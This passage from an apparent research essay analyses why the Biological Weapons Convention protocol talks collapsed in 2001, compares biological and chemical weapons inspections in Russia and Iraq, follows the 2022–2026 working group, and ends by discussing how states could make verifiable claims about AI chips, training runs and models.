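| Use of a weapon on the accuser's own territory | Unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Use of a weapon on another state's territory | Unless a majority votes to stop it |
| An outbreak of disease on the accuser's own territory | Unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| An outbreak of disease on another state's territory | Only if a majority votes for it |

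Under the chemical treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council object. The biological weapons protocol would instead have required a vote in favor before investigators could enter a suspect facility. If all 51 members of the protocol's council voted, the accuser would have needed 26 votes. The host would then have had to admit up to 25 investigators within 108 hours of being notified, and they would have had 84 hours at the site. The host would have had the final say over what they saw and could have refused to let them take samples, but it was supposed to make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation by other means.

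Tóth gave Russia and the developing countries much less than they had asked for. He defined a biological weapon in the BWC's own words. He left governments in control of their exports and asked them only to report on how they ran those controls.

### The American objections

On 25 July 2001, the third day of what was meant to be the last session, US delegation head Donald Mahley told the group that his government could not accept the composite text "even with changes". The US did not want to continue negotiating any such agreement. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that a policy review by the new George W. Bush administration had found 37 problems with the draft. Mahley set out the main ones in his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

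Mahley began with the number of sites that might be relevant to the BWC. American officials had counted those in their own country and found thousands, possibly tens of thousands, with new ones opening and old ones closing all the time. No list of them could be complete or stay accurate for long. Mahley said that leaving a chemical plant off a country's declaration looks suspicious in itself, but leaving off a biology laboratory would not.

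Most visits would also take place in rich democracies, because they have most of the world's biotechnology, even though they are the countries least likely to be making weapons. States would declare a somewhat arbitrary selection of their relevant sites, and visitors would see a random sample of that selection. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness" and said it would deter nobody.

Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had gone further before Congress two weeks earlier. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002), he argued that no protocol could improve verification of the BWC. He said that sites capable of weapons work include breweries and yogurt makers, and that a violator could use an undeclared site, or hide the work at a declared one and clean up before inspectors arrived. In his view,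 only intelligence, especially from people inside a programme, could reveal the programme's purpose.

James Leonard, a retired American disarmament ambassador, replied at the same hearing. He agreed that the protocol could not detect a secret programme with high confidence, but pointed out that the chemical and nuclear treaties also depend on intent and deal with dual-use technology. He wanted Congress to consider whether a government thinking about a weapons programme could be certain that no defector would turn up with documents or a sample. Leonard thought such a government would probably refuse to join. That weakens his case somewhat, because inspectors would never visit a state that stayed out, though other governments would at least have known from its refusal where to look.

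Mahley's next objection concerned biodefence, where the United States had the largest programme of any state at the talks and therefore the most to lose. If states declared only part of their defence work, a violator could hide weapons research in the undeclared part, but a full declaration would show an enemy where American defences were weak. Tóth had tried to find a compromise, and Mahley told him that it had both faults.

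Trade secrets raised a similar problem. A drug company's production capacity may reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment may be what lets it produce more cheaply than its rivals. The host could cover sensitive items, but then a competitor or a hostile government might claim that it had something to hide. At the July hearing, however, Mahley acknowledged that a site could dictate what access visitors got on a random visit. He also said that the US government had never held an official practice visit at an American drug company. The companies were reluctant because the government would have had to share the results with their competitors. The American warning about drug companies may have been right, but it was not based on trial inspections like those that preceded the chemical treaty.

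Mahley also objected to demands that the United States give up its export controls, in particular the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their controls on materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. Tóth's draft did not require this. Rissanen (2001) notes in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* that Mahley spent much of his speech criticising what other delegations wanted rather than what the draft would have done.

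American diplomats had helped to weaken the draft, and Mahley acknowledged that it contained several elements they had demanded, especially on biodefence. Cuba later complained that the United States had insisted on easing several clauses and then rejected the text partly for being weak. But Mahley said American analysts had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not give a useful or complete picture. If he was right, redrafting could not have saved the protocol.

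### Whether the talks were already lost

Ward, deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001, argues that the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. He blames the 1994 mandate, which let several governments pursue aims that had little to do with catching violators.

He criticizes Russia most harshly. In 1995 its delegates proposed definitions for more than a dozen terms in the BWC, including "biological agent" and "hostile purposes", and a Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted the protocol to set a threshold quantity for each germ or toxin, below which a laboratory would be presumed innocent. This would have replaced the general purpose criterion, under which no quantity is automatically lawful, with a permitted amount. Because bacteria multiply,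 a government could have kept a few permitted grams and grown enough for a weapon within days of deciding to use one.

Russia also tried to limit investigations. It first proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise them, and later that investigators should ignore evidence from defectors. It opposed any investigation of suspicious disease outbreaks, such as the one at Sverdlovsk in 1979, when people died of anthrax near a secret Soviet weapons plant. Ward concludes from circumstantial evidence that Russia was protecting a continuing weapons programme. Russian diplomats said they wanted to clarify the protocol's scope. Whatever the motive, the proposals would have made a violation harder to prove.

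The dispute over exports was just as serious. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to oblige governments to license a sale whenever the buyer's government promised to use the goods peacefully. A government denied a licence could appeal to a panel of experts, whose majority decision would be binding. To defend a refusal, the exporter would have had to persuade the panel that the buyer had a weapons programme, probably by revealing what its spies knew. The four countries also wanted members of the Australia Group to disband it. Developing countries considered the existing controls discriminatory and contrary to the promise in Article X. In 1999 the Non-Aligned Movement also proposed giving requests for technical help priority over random visits, so enough requests in a year would have left no random visits.

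Western governments might have resisted more effectively if they had agreed with each other. The European Union wanted something close to the chemical treaty, with broad declarations, random inspections and a large organisation. One camp in Washington was sympathetic, while another thought the analogy with chemistry was false and wanted few declarations and strong investigations. According to Ward, American policy drifted from the second camp's position towards a mixture of the two between 1995 and 2000, and the United States never led the talks as it had led earlier ones. Mahley was evidently in the second camp. Dando and Whitby (2025) report that in 2010 he called the chemical treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations.

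Ward describes the session of April and May 2001, the first after Tóth issued his composite text, as an impending "train wreck". On 4 May, China, Pakistan and Iran, among others, issued a joint statement asking the group to return to the rolling text. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on grounds of national security, and Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of disease outbreaks. But Ward had left the delegation before the composite text appeared, and other observers were more hopeful. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reported that the same session ended "with applause and some sense of accomplishment".

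By July, support for Tóth's text had grown. Brazil spoke for 35 countries that wanted to use it to conclude the talks quickly. Iran and Cuba, which had resisted the text in the spring, said they were ready to work from it, and India said that delegates could settle the remaining issues within the text's framework. Before Mahley spoke, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the negotiation had backed it as the basis for a final decision, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002).

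These speeches are good evidence that most of the group wanted to finish, but they do not show that it would have. A government can accept a text as a basis for talks and still refuse to sign the result. Tóth himself listed six areas that needed more work, including definitions, declarations, investigations and exports. Some diplomats told Rissanen that a few delegations may have endorsed the text to "score cheap points", because they expected the Americans to reject it. The deadlock Ward predicted was quite possible, but the United States withdrew before the others had to show whether they would compromise.

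Officials from the Clinton and Bush administrations also disagreed about whether Clinton would have signed the protocol. Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, said that Clinton's government would probably have reached the same conclusion as Bush's. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, wrote that his government would have "embraced" the protocol.

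### Why the others stopped

Most delegations answered Mahley politely. Belgium, speaking for the European Union, disagreed that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits or that nothing could make the text acceptable. Australia thought the protocol would make cheating harder and that its safeguards would protect secrets. The Australian ambassador also pointed out that the talks had other problems, since some governments had never shown much urgency and others wanted weaker compliance rules or an end to export controls. Brazil said that no treaty could be foolproof, and that none could rest on verification without cooperation in science and trade.

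Iran was angrier. Its ambassador called the American statement "totally unjustifiable" and said that if Washington had announced its view years earlier, the group could have saved a great deal of time and energy. China waited until the last day to say that one country's position had made real negotiations impossible.

The other countries could in theory have finished the protocol without the United States. Governments had just chosen to go ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after Bush rejected it, and delegates in Geneva discussed whether to "do a Kyoto". By the end of the second week they had decided against it. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and many diplomats told Rissanen that an agreement without American participation would be meaningless. Some also expected China and Russia to stay out if the Americans did, which would have left the protocol's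 supporters inspecting one another. Even Iran said that the protocol needed every country with advanced biotechnology. When Tóth consulted some thirty delegations, a large majority still supported his text, but many thought that continuing without the United States could do more harm than good.

The group spent its last two weeks trying to write a report on the failure of the talks. Cuba and Iran wanted the report to name the United States, which refused to accept any reference to itself. Brazil, Chile and Mexico suggested saying "one delegation" instead. When that failed, Tóth proposed a one-paragraph report stating that the mandate was still in force, but several non-aligned countries rejected it as too little. The session ended in the early hours of 18 August without a report.

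### From the 2001 review conference to the working group

The members met again that November for a scheduled review conference, a few weeks after anthrax letters had killed five people in the United States. John Bolton, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, opened by accusing Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya, Sudan and Syria of having or seeking biological weapons. He said the protocol would have given proliferators a stamp of approval. Pearson and colleagues replied that a government with a secret programme would hardly join an agreement that increased its chances of exposure, and noted that Washington had not used the BWC's procedures against the countries it accused.

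Bolton's alternatives were mostly measures for each government to carry out itself, such as making biological weapons work a crime and controlling access to dangerous germs. He also proposed international investigations of suspicious outbreaks at the request of the UN secretary-general. Other delegations would accept several of these ideas, and by the last day they had agreed on most of a final declaration. They had avoided arguing about the future of the Ad Hoc Group, which one diplomat called a "Sleeping Beauty" better left alone (Rissanen 2002, *Left in Limbo*).

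On 7 December, with less than two hours of the conference left, the United States offered to accept annual meetings in exchange for ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. It had not warned its allies. European delegates boycotted a meeting of the Western group, and the conference suspended itself for a year to avoid complete failure. An American official told Brugger that the conference was already stuck over how to describe violations and that the Europeans had used the proposal as an excuse (*BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*). European officials called the proposal sabotage. When members reconvened in November 2002, they settled for annual meetings to discuss subjects such as national laws and codes of conduct. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since 2001, although its mandate is still formally in force.

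Members did not seriously return to verification until December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the BWC, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The conference also asked the group to recommend two new bodies, one to help members with scientific cooperation and the other to follow advances in science. Neither would carry out inspections. Like its predecessor, the group decides by consensus. Its current chairman is Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who worked on a compromise over scientific cooperation at the 2001 review conference.

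Some of the old disputes have come back too. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), importing countries at the group's August 2026 session still wanted a way to challenge refused exports, and exporting countries still wanted to make export decisions themselves. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. On the first day, after several delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal talks, Meyer told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody."

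The next morning Meyer announced that delegates had agreed on 90.6 percent of the text. The figure overstates the progress, because a government can withdraw its agreement to any paragraph if the whole document fails. Meyer had also set aside some of the hardest questions, including when the new bodies would need consensus. The session ended on 21 August with only a brief procedural report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The last scheduled session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference in 2027 will decide what to do with the result.

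The United States made its own proposal in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can ...". He did not explain how it would work. The idea has had little visible effect on the talks in Geneva. In the first two days of the August 2026 session, the American interventions that CBW Events described concerned the legal status of verification, outside donors, the choice of scientific experts and a set of biosecurity guidelines associated with the Chinese city of Tianjin.

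Software could help with some of the work that VEREX listed in 1993. It could read far more scientific papers than any team of analysts, compare them with trade records and satellite pictures, and point out a laboratory whose purchases did not match its published research. But members do not have to declare their laboratories, and no inspector has a right to enter one, so the software would have to rely on public sources, voluntary forms and whatever intelligence governments chose to share. The compulsory declarations and visits in Tóth's text would have given it much more information.

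## Why chemistry got inspectors and biology did not

The chemical and biological treaties ban weapons in much the same way, and many of the same governments negotiated inspections for both within about a decade. Yet OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants all year round, while no inspector has a right to enter a biological one. Some explanations concern germs and the laboratories that handle them, and others concern the negotiators and their governments. A good explanation should show why biology is harder to inspect than chemistry, or why the talks on biological inspections ended in July 2001 with more than 50 governments willing to work from the chairman's text, but few explanations show both.

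### Quantities and sites

An army that wants to fight with chemical weapons needs tonnes of them. Ward points out that a few kilograms of a biological agent, spread over a city, could sicken or kill thousands of people, and that the equipment to make it might fit in one room. A government would not need a stockpile if it could take over a vaccine plant when it decided to attack. The bookkeeping that works at a chemical plant is therefore much less useful at a biological one. Five missing tonnes of thiodiglycol would show up in the accounts, but someone could take a few drops of a bacterial culture and grow as much as they like elsewhere.

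Biological sites are also more numerous, and what inspectors find there is more ambiguous. *A Personal Assessment of the BWC Protocol Negotiations* (Mahley, 2010) argued that chemical weapons production was expensive, left a recognisable footprint and depended on a limited number of plants, so an affordable number of inspectors could deter it. Inspectors who find sarin can reasonably infer a weapons programme, but anthrax may come from work on a cattle vaccine. Mahley thought smallpox was probably the only biological agent that would be clear evidence of a weapons programme.

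These arguments are persuasive for small programmes. Around 2000, a Pentagon agency secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially bought equipment and grew harmless bacteria there to find out whether such a project would attract attention. But a state preparing for germ warfare also has to test how germs spread through the air, fill munitions and train troops, which is harder to hide. The chemical treaty can't reliably catch small programmes either, as the Salisbury poisoning showed, but governments accepted its inspectors anyway.

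### The odds of a visit

To illustrate Mahley's complaint about random visits, suppose 10,000 sites could hide a weapons programme and inspectors visit 100 of them, chosen at random, each year. Each site then has a 1 percent chance of a visit in any given year, and just under a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one visit in ten years. A site would have to operate for 69 years before a visit became more likely than not.

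Inspectors under the protocol would not have chosen from all 10,000, however, because states would have declared only certain kinds of laboratory and plant. A shorter list raises each site's chance of a visit, and with 500 sites on it, 100 visits a year would give each a 20 percent chance. The table uses an invented list of 500 declared sites, 200 of them in one large country, and applies the draft's limits, which work out at 60 to 90 random visits a year worldwide and seven in any one country.

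| Site | Random visits a year | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10,000 possible sites | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| One of 500 declared sites | 60 | 12% | 72% |
| One of 500 declared sites | 90 | 18% | 86% |
| One of 200 declared sites in a country at its limit | 7 | 3.5% | 30% |
| An undeclared site | any number | 0% | 0% |

A government planning a violation would choose the last row. The rules for declaring sites would not necessarily have prevented this, because they relied partly on containment, which is a poor indicator of weapons work. Mahley recalls that the American weapons programme of the 1950s often operated at the second-lowest of today's four safety levels and vaccinated its staff. Visitors could also miss a violation. If they had a one in ten chance of noticing something wrong, an 18 percent chance of a visit would mean a 1.8 percent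 chance of getting caught.

Random visits were meant mostly to keep the declarations honest and were not the protocol's main way of catching violators, so these numbers are not damning. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a September 2001 editorial in the bulletin of the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group, describes declarations, visits and investigations as a single system meant to make any government doubt that it could keep a weapons programme hidden. A violator using a declared plant would have had to keep its staff and paperwork ready for visitors. If it used a secret plant instead, it would have lost the cover of a legitimate business, and other governments that found out about the plant could have asked for an investigation.

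They might well have found out from a defector. A programme with a 5 percent chance each year of losing an insider who talks has a 40 percent chance of losing one within ten years. Investigators could then have gone to the building the defector described. The step most likely to fail was the majority vote needed to send them, which has nothing to do with the odds of a random visit.

Declarations are useful even before anyone checks them, because they give other governments something to compare with their own intelligence. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) quotes John Gee, a deputy head of the OPCW, as saying that chemical declarations had answered many questions for which governments previously had only press reports and intelligence estimates. The BWC's voluntary forms are a poor substitute. *How Would an AI Verification System Work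 in the Biological Weapons Convention?* (Georgetown Security Studies Review) cites the treaty staff's 2025 report that 74 of the 113 governments that had submitted a form restricted access to it.

### Inspectors in Russia

By the time the protocol talks began, inspectors had already tried to find out whether biological sites were what their owners said they were. The most important case was the Soviet Union. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and no treaty gave anyone a right to check. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that there had been weapons work in the city. That year, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed victims' families and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the leak. The team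 established this 13 years after the leak and without entering the plant, which is strong evidence that investigating suspicious outbreaks can work. According to Ward, Russian delegates at the protocol talks still blamed tainted meat.

Western governments learned the size of the Soviet programme when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in late 1989. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the Soviet government had set up in 1973, the year after it signed the BWC. Under British and American pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to let a joint team visit four Biopreparat institutes. The British microbiologist David Kelly, who took part in the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002).

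The team arrived in January 1991, after negotiations so long that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing aerosols. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they worked on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad, the visitors saw enclosed milling machines that could have ground dried germs into a fine powder, but their hosts said the machines were for grinding salt.

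Russia promised more access in September 1992, under an agreement with Britain and the United States that let each side visit any non-military biological site in the other's territory on 24 hours' notice. The joint team visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including Obolensk again. At the other three it found large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines and far more containment than the current work required. The team was comparing each site's equipment with its stated work, as an OPCW inspector does at an ink plant.

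The team still missed a lot. On the early visits it could not work through documents, and the two sides argued over sampling. Later, the Russians defined a site by its legal boundary, so the visitors could inspect the suspicious institute next door only by giving up a visit elsewhere. Above all, Russia never opened its military laboratories. In 2001 the Harvard Sussex editorial still raised the question of how to resolve doubts about three of them, including the one in Sverdlovsk, by then renamed Ekaterinburg.

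The visits stopped in 1994, largely because Russia would neither account fully for the old programme nor let anyone into the military sites. They had also become unpopular in America because the Russians had the right to visit Western sites too. In February 1994 the Russians chose two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let them in. The next month a Russian team visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. With help from government advisers, the company handled the team's requests comfortably and showed that it was not making weapons.

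Kelly says these visits influenced British ideas for the protocol. The British government thus had the same experience as the American one and still wanted biological inspections.

### Inspectors in Iraq

UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. The Council's inspectorate, UNSCOM, could go anywhere, take samples, demand documents and fly over the country. Sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq complied. Iraq often obstructed the inspectors, but no biological inspectors elsewhere have had such broad legal rights.

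The inspectors still missed the main factory at first. Iraq said it had never had biological weapons. When a team visited a plant called Al Hakam in the autumn of 1991, the staff said it made animal feed, and the inspectors had no proof otherwise.

The proof came from purchase records. UNSCOM learned from foreign suppliers and their governments that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria, in 1988. Iraqi officials said it was for diagnostic work in hospitals, but Iraqi hospitals had used less than 200 kilograms between 1987 and 1994. Much of the medium had also arrived in large drums, although hospital laboratories normally buy it in small packages because it spoils after opening. About 17 tonnes were missing, and the inspectors didn't believe the official explanations, which included looting.

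On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but still denied putting them into weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then acknowledged filling about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam the following year.

Bookkeeping can work in biology if inspectors count the growth medium used to culture germs. It worked in Iraq because the programme was big. A government that needed only a few sacks of medium could have hidden them among ordinary hospital supplies. The inspectors could show that Iraq's declaration was false, but not what had become of the medium. Iraq said it had destroyed its weapons in 1991, and UNSCOM was never able to fully confirm this. Years later, the American government cited the missing material in its case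 for invading Iraq. After the invasion in 2003, its investigators found no biological weapons.

### A study of 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to isolate the effect of technology by comparing many kinds of weapon. They listed every weapon, or vehicle for delivering one, that states have used since the start of the industrial revolution, and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, from railcars to cyber weapons. They split those that had changed enough over time into periods, which made 29 episodes. For each episode, they wrote a case study and graded distinguishability and integration as high or low, with separate integration grades for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Then they compared the grades with the agreements that states had reached.

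They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported their theory and five were neutral. They graded only one, biology since 1953, as "moderate". Of the five technologies in their "dead zone", only biology has a treaty, and that treaty has no inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe give chemistry and modern biology the same grades: low distinguishability, low integration in the armed forces and high integration in the economy. The grades therefore do not explain why only chemistry got inspectors. In their appendix, they separate the two by asking whether military or commercial worries mattered more. In the chemical talks, they say, the armed forces saw few risks in inspection, and companies had manageable concerns because theirs was a mature industry that domestic authorities already inspected. Biotechnology companies were doing fast-moving research and had much more to protect.

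This is plausible, but Vaynman and Volpe decided which worry had prevailed when they already knew how both cases had turned out. A diplomat who had their grades in 1990 could not have predicted from them which treaty would get inspectors. To isolate the effect of technology, they also set aside the balance of power, domestic politics and enforcement, and hold states' ability to monitor each other constant. We therefore can't learn from their study how much a change of president mattered. Even to explain the BWC of 1972, they have to turn to politics. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat.

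### Chemical makers and drug makers

Mahley agrees that industry mattered. He says American chemical companies gave the CWC "very solid support" throughout, and that ratification would have been out of the question without it. The companies also had a commercial interest in the treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

Chemistry got inspectors partly because chemical companies can often hide their secrets easily during an inspection. Negotiators agreed, for example, that inspectors would take samples only at points in the process where no secret catalyst was present, and would have a limited view of control panels that showed temperatures and pressures. Drug makers told American officials that similar rules would not protect them. Some firms still dominated a market after their patent had expired because their version of the drug was purer, in one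 case by about 3 percent. They argued that a visitor could learn how they did it by looking at the production line.

Many companies had assumed that the protocol would not affect them, because it focused on high-containment laboratories and they worked at a lower level. American negotiators then made some friendly, presumably informal, practice visits and found that companies' procedures for meeting the US drug regulator's purity standards often amounted to high containment. More plants might therefore face inspection than expected.

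The Russian visits had also given companies a reason to fear for their reputations. Mahley recalls that the visitors did not accuse their hosts of making weapons, but said they could not "rule out" that someone might divert the equipment. No drug company can disprove that, and Pfizer and the other hosts warned the rest of the industry about it.

It is less clear how hard the industry fought. Vaynman and Volpe describe its opposition as active and strong. Mahley, who had good reason to emphasise that opposition, says companies were not firmly against a protocol from the start and calls their support "tepid if not cool". By 2001 the draft also included much of what they wanted, such as the host's control over what visitors saw, and European governments with large drug industries backed it. American companies probably did more damage by failing to give the protocol strong support than by campaigning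 against it, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate and no president could count on them to help find the votes.

### Biodefence secrets

The Pentagon worried partly about its laboratories abroad, which study diseases that might infect American troops. Mahley says it feared losing them if hostile inspectors cast suspicion on their work. Defensive research also reveals more in biology than in chemistry. A gas mask protects against most poison gases and so reveals little about a country's weaknesses, but a vaccine usually protects against one disease, so a list of a country's vaccines helps show which germs it has no protection against.

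The United States had also kept some of its biological work quiet. On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley rejected the protocol, the *New York Times* reported on several secret projects, including the Nevada germ plant and tests of a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Diplomats who spoke to Rissanen for *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (2002) said the United States had not reported this work in its annual BWC forms. The protocol would have required at least a summary of it.

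That gave the American government a definite reason to dislike the draft, though the timing does not prove it was decisive. Britain supported the protocol even though it had a well-known biodefence laboratory at Porton Down. The Harvard Sussex editorial, which went to press around the time of the newspaper report, argued that other states would generally find biodefence work reassuring if a government declared it routinely, and alarming if they learned about it from a leak.

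### The mandate and the consensus rule

Ward blames the mixed mandate and the consensus rule, and Mahley largely agrees. He says the governments that wanted security and those that wanted technology each thought their own aim was the main point of the talks, so neither side could give way.

Other negotiations have produced treaties under the same conditions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also combines inspections with a promise of access to peaceful technology, and that bargain is part of why so many states joined. The chemical weapons talks also required consensus. Ward himself describes how a chairman's compromise text broke the deadlock there and in the nuclear test ban talks, after some late concessions to the states that objected. When India blocked the test ban treaty in 1996, the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote.

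Ward replies that the protocol's critics were more numerous and more dissatisfied than in either of those cases. That was true in May 2001, but the critics risked very little by objecting while everyone expected the Americans to object too. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* describes hard-line non-aligned governments as eagerly exploiting American scepticism. Nobody found out what Iran or Pakistan would have done if the United States had come to the last session wanting an agreement.

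### American leadership and the new administration

The United States had wanted the chemical treaty. Mahley writes that from 1989 the highest levels of the American government pushed agencies to make decisions on the CWC, sometimes after "bruising" internal fights, and then held to those decisions. They never did this for the protocol. Cabinet officials did not discuss it regularly, and agencies criticized other countries' proposals but seldom offered better ones. Some American officials privately told other delegations that Washington might back down if they rejected its position, so those delegations waited for concessions that never came instead of revising the text.

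Dando and Whitby find that the American attitude was different earlier. At the 1994 conference that set up the talks, Mahley himself said that declarations and visits should be considered as "a solid foundation for the verification regime". In 1998 the United States joined 28 other states in a paper calling for declarations, visits and investigations. Mahley says American agencies learned more about the difficulties after that, and they may have. But germs were as easy to grow in 1998 as in 2001, so biology alone can't explain the change.

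The change of president explains why the rejection was so final. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few states expected the United States to reject the format of the negotiations as well as the text. A government that only disliked the text could have asked for amendments. The Bush administration was sceptical of such treaties in general. In 2001 it also abandoned the Kyoto Protocol and announced that it would withdraw from its Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia.

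### Timing

The chemical talks finished at an unusually good moment. The Soviet Union had accepted inspections in 1987, and by 1992 the Cold War was over, and Washington and Moscow both wanted to get rid of their stockpiles. The biological talks did not start until 1995, by which time Russia had spent several years evading questions about its biological weapons programme.

Other arms control agreements still succeeded after the Chemical Weapons Convention. States finished negotiating the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that gave its nuclear inspectors wider access. The political climate later got worse, and the US Senate's vote against the test ban in October 1999 was a bad sign for any new treaty. Negotiators were still working on the biological weapons protocol by then, partly through bad luck and partly because they had been slow.

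The order of events mattered in another way. In the chemical talks, Western governments would not accept a ban without inspections, so anyone who wanted the ban had to accept inspectors. In biology, governments had agreed to a ban without inspections in 1972. By 2001 the United States already had everyone else's promise not to make biological weapons, and those promises still held after it rejected the protocol. Russia and Iran were in the same position. Governments that wanted inspectors had little left to offer in exchange.

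### What made biology hard and what killed the protocol

Biology is hard to inspect mainly because a weapons programme can be small and use ordinary equipment, which no rule about access can change. The second obstacle is commercial secrecy, since anyone who walks through a plant can see some of its secrets, and the third is biodefence. The visits in Russia and Iraq suggest that inspectors can still find a large programme if they have good intelligence and can insist on getting in, but there is much less reason to think they could find a small one.

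These difficulties weakened the protocol, but the immediate reason the talks ended was that the Bush administration decided to reject any protocol of this kind. The difficulties had been just as great in 1994, when the United States supported negotiations, and they applied equally to Britain and the other countries that wanted to finish. The second most important reason was that no one powerful in the United States wanted a protocol. Clinton's cabinet had not made it a priority, drug companies were lukewarm and the Pentagon was worried, so rejecting the draft did little political harm to the administration at home.

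The early ban is probably the third most important reason, because it left so little to bargain with. The mandate and the consensus rule come next, though their rank is the least certain. If the United States had stayed, they might well have become the main obstacle, and Ward would have been right about the outcome. Timing comes last, given what other negotiators achieved in 1996 and 1997.

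## Writing an AI promise so that it can be checked

Inspectors can check chemical plants partly because negotiators translated a ban on purposes into limits on quantities, such as the one-tonne limit on a country's Schedule 1 chemicals. A government that tells its rivals "our AI is for civilian use" gives them no such limit to measure against. The promise leaves unclear which AI it covers, when it takes effect, and whether a chatbot that helps an army with payroll counts as military. It may be only a statement of intent, which Harack and colleagues exclude from their study as unverifiable.

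### Turning one promise into six claims

A claim that inspectors can check needs a subject, such as chips or a training run; a threshold, below which the parties agree not to worry; a time, either a date or a period; and a test, which is an observation that could prove the claim false. The table shows the promise rewritten this way for an imaginary country, with invented numbers. The last row is the claim that nothing relevant exists outside the declarations.

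| Claim | Subject | Threshold | Time | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | AI chips that the country or its companies control | Groups of 1,000 or more | 1 January, with later moves reported within a week | Inspectors count the chips at randomly chosen sites |
| Size | Training runs | 10²⁶ operations | The whole year | Running time and power readings match the declared totals |
| Data and code | What went into each declared run | Weapons data below 1 percent | From the start of the run to the finished weights | Agreed software searches the data, and the verifier re-executes random pieces of the run |
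| Model | Models running on civilian chips | Any model using 100 chips or more | The whole year | The running model's fingerprint matches one on an agreed list |
| Use | Outputs of those models | No use for choosing targets | The whole year | Agreed software examines a random sample of requests and customers |
| Nothing elsewhere | Chips and work missing from the declarations | 1,000 chips, or the same amount of running time | The whole year | Satellite pictures, sales records and informants reveal nothing undeclared |

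A chemical plant's yearly totals are informative partly because a plant takes time to change products. A data centre can switch to other work in seconds, so a claim about which model is running has to cover the whole period, not just the day of an inspection. Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments that may matter: when the prover applies the rule, when it hands over a commitment, when the verifier checks it, and when other states respond to a violation. A long gap between the commitment and the check helps the prover protect its secrets but also lets a violation go unnoticed for longer.

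A stricter threshold can be harder to verify. Suppose inspectors can recognise weapons data and may examine random items from a training set. If 1 percent of the items are weapons data, 300 draws give a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. But if a state promises to include no weapons data at all, a single file among a billion would break the promise, and the inspectors would almost certainly miss it. Baker and colleagues accept a similar limit, since their methods could verify a rule about 90 percent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it. The drawback of a looser promise is that 1 percent of ten trillion words is still 100 billion words, enough to hold many weapons manuals.

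Violations can also add up across claims. If each claim has a limit of 1,000 chips, a government could hide 900 at a secret site and use another 900 off the books at a declared one without exceeding either limit. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, such as setting each limit at half the amount the parties care about.

The choice of claims also affects what engineers have to build. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples of claims: that certain chips are only running inference, that the model on them has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. All three are about computing rather than how people use the model's outputs. Amodo adds that some verification tools work for only one claim. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted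 Processors* (2026), for example, proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the owner can show it ran nothing undeclared. It does not address whether the declared work was allowed.

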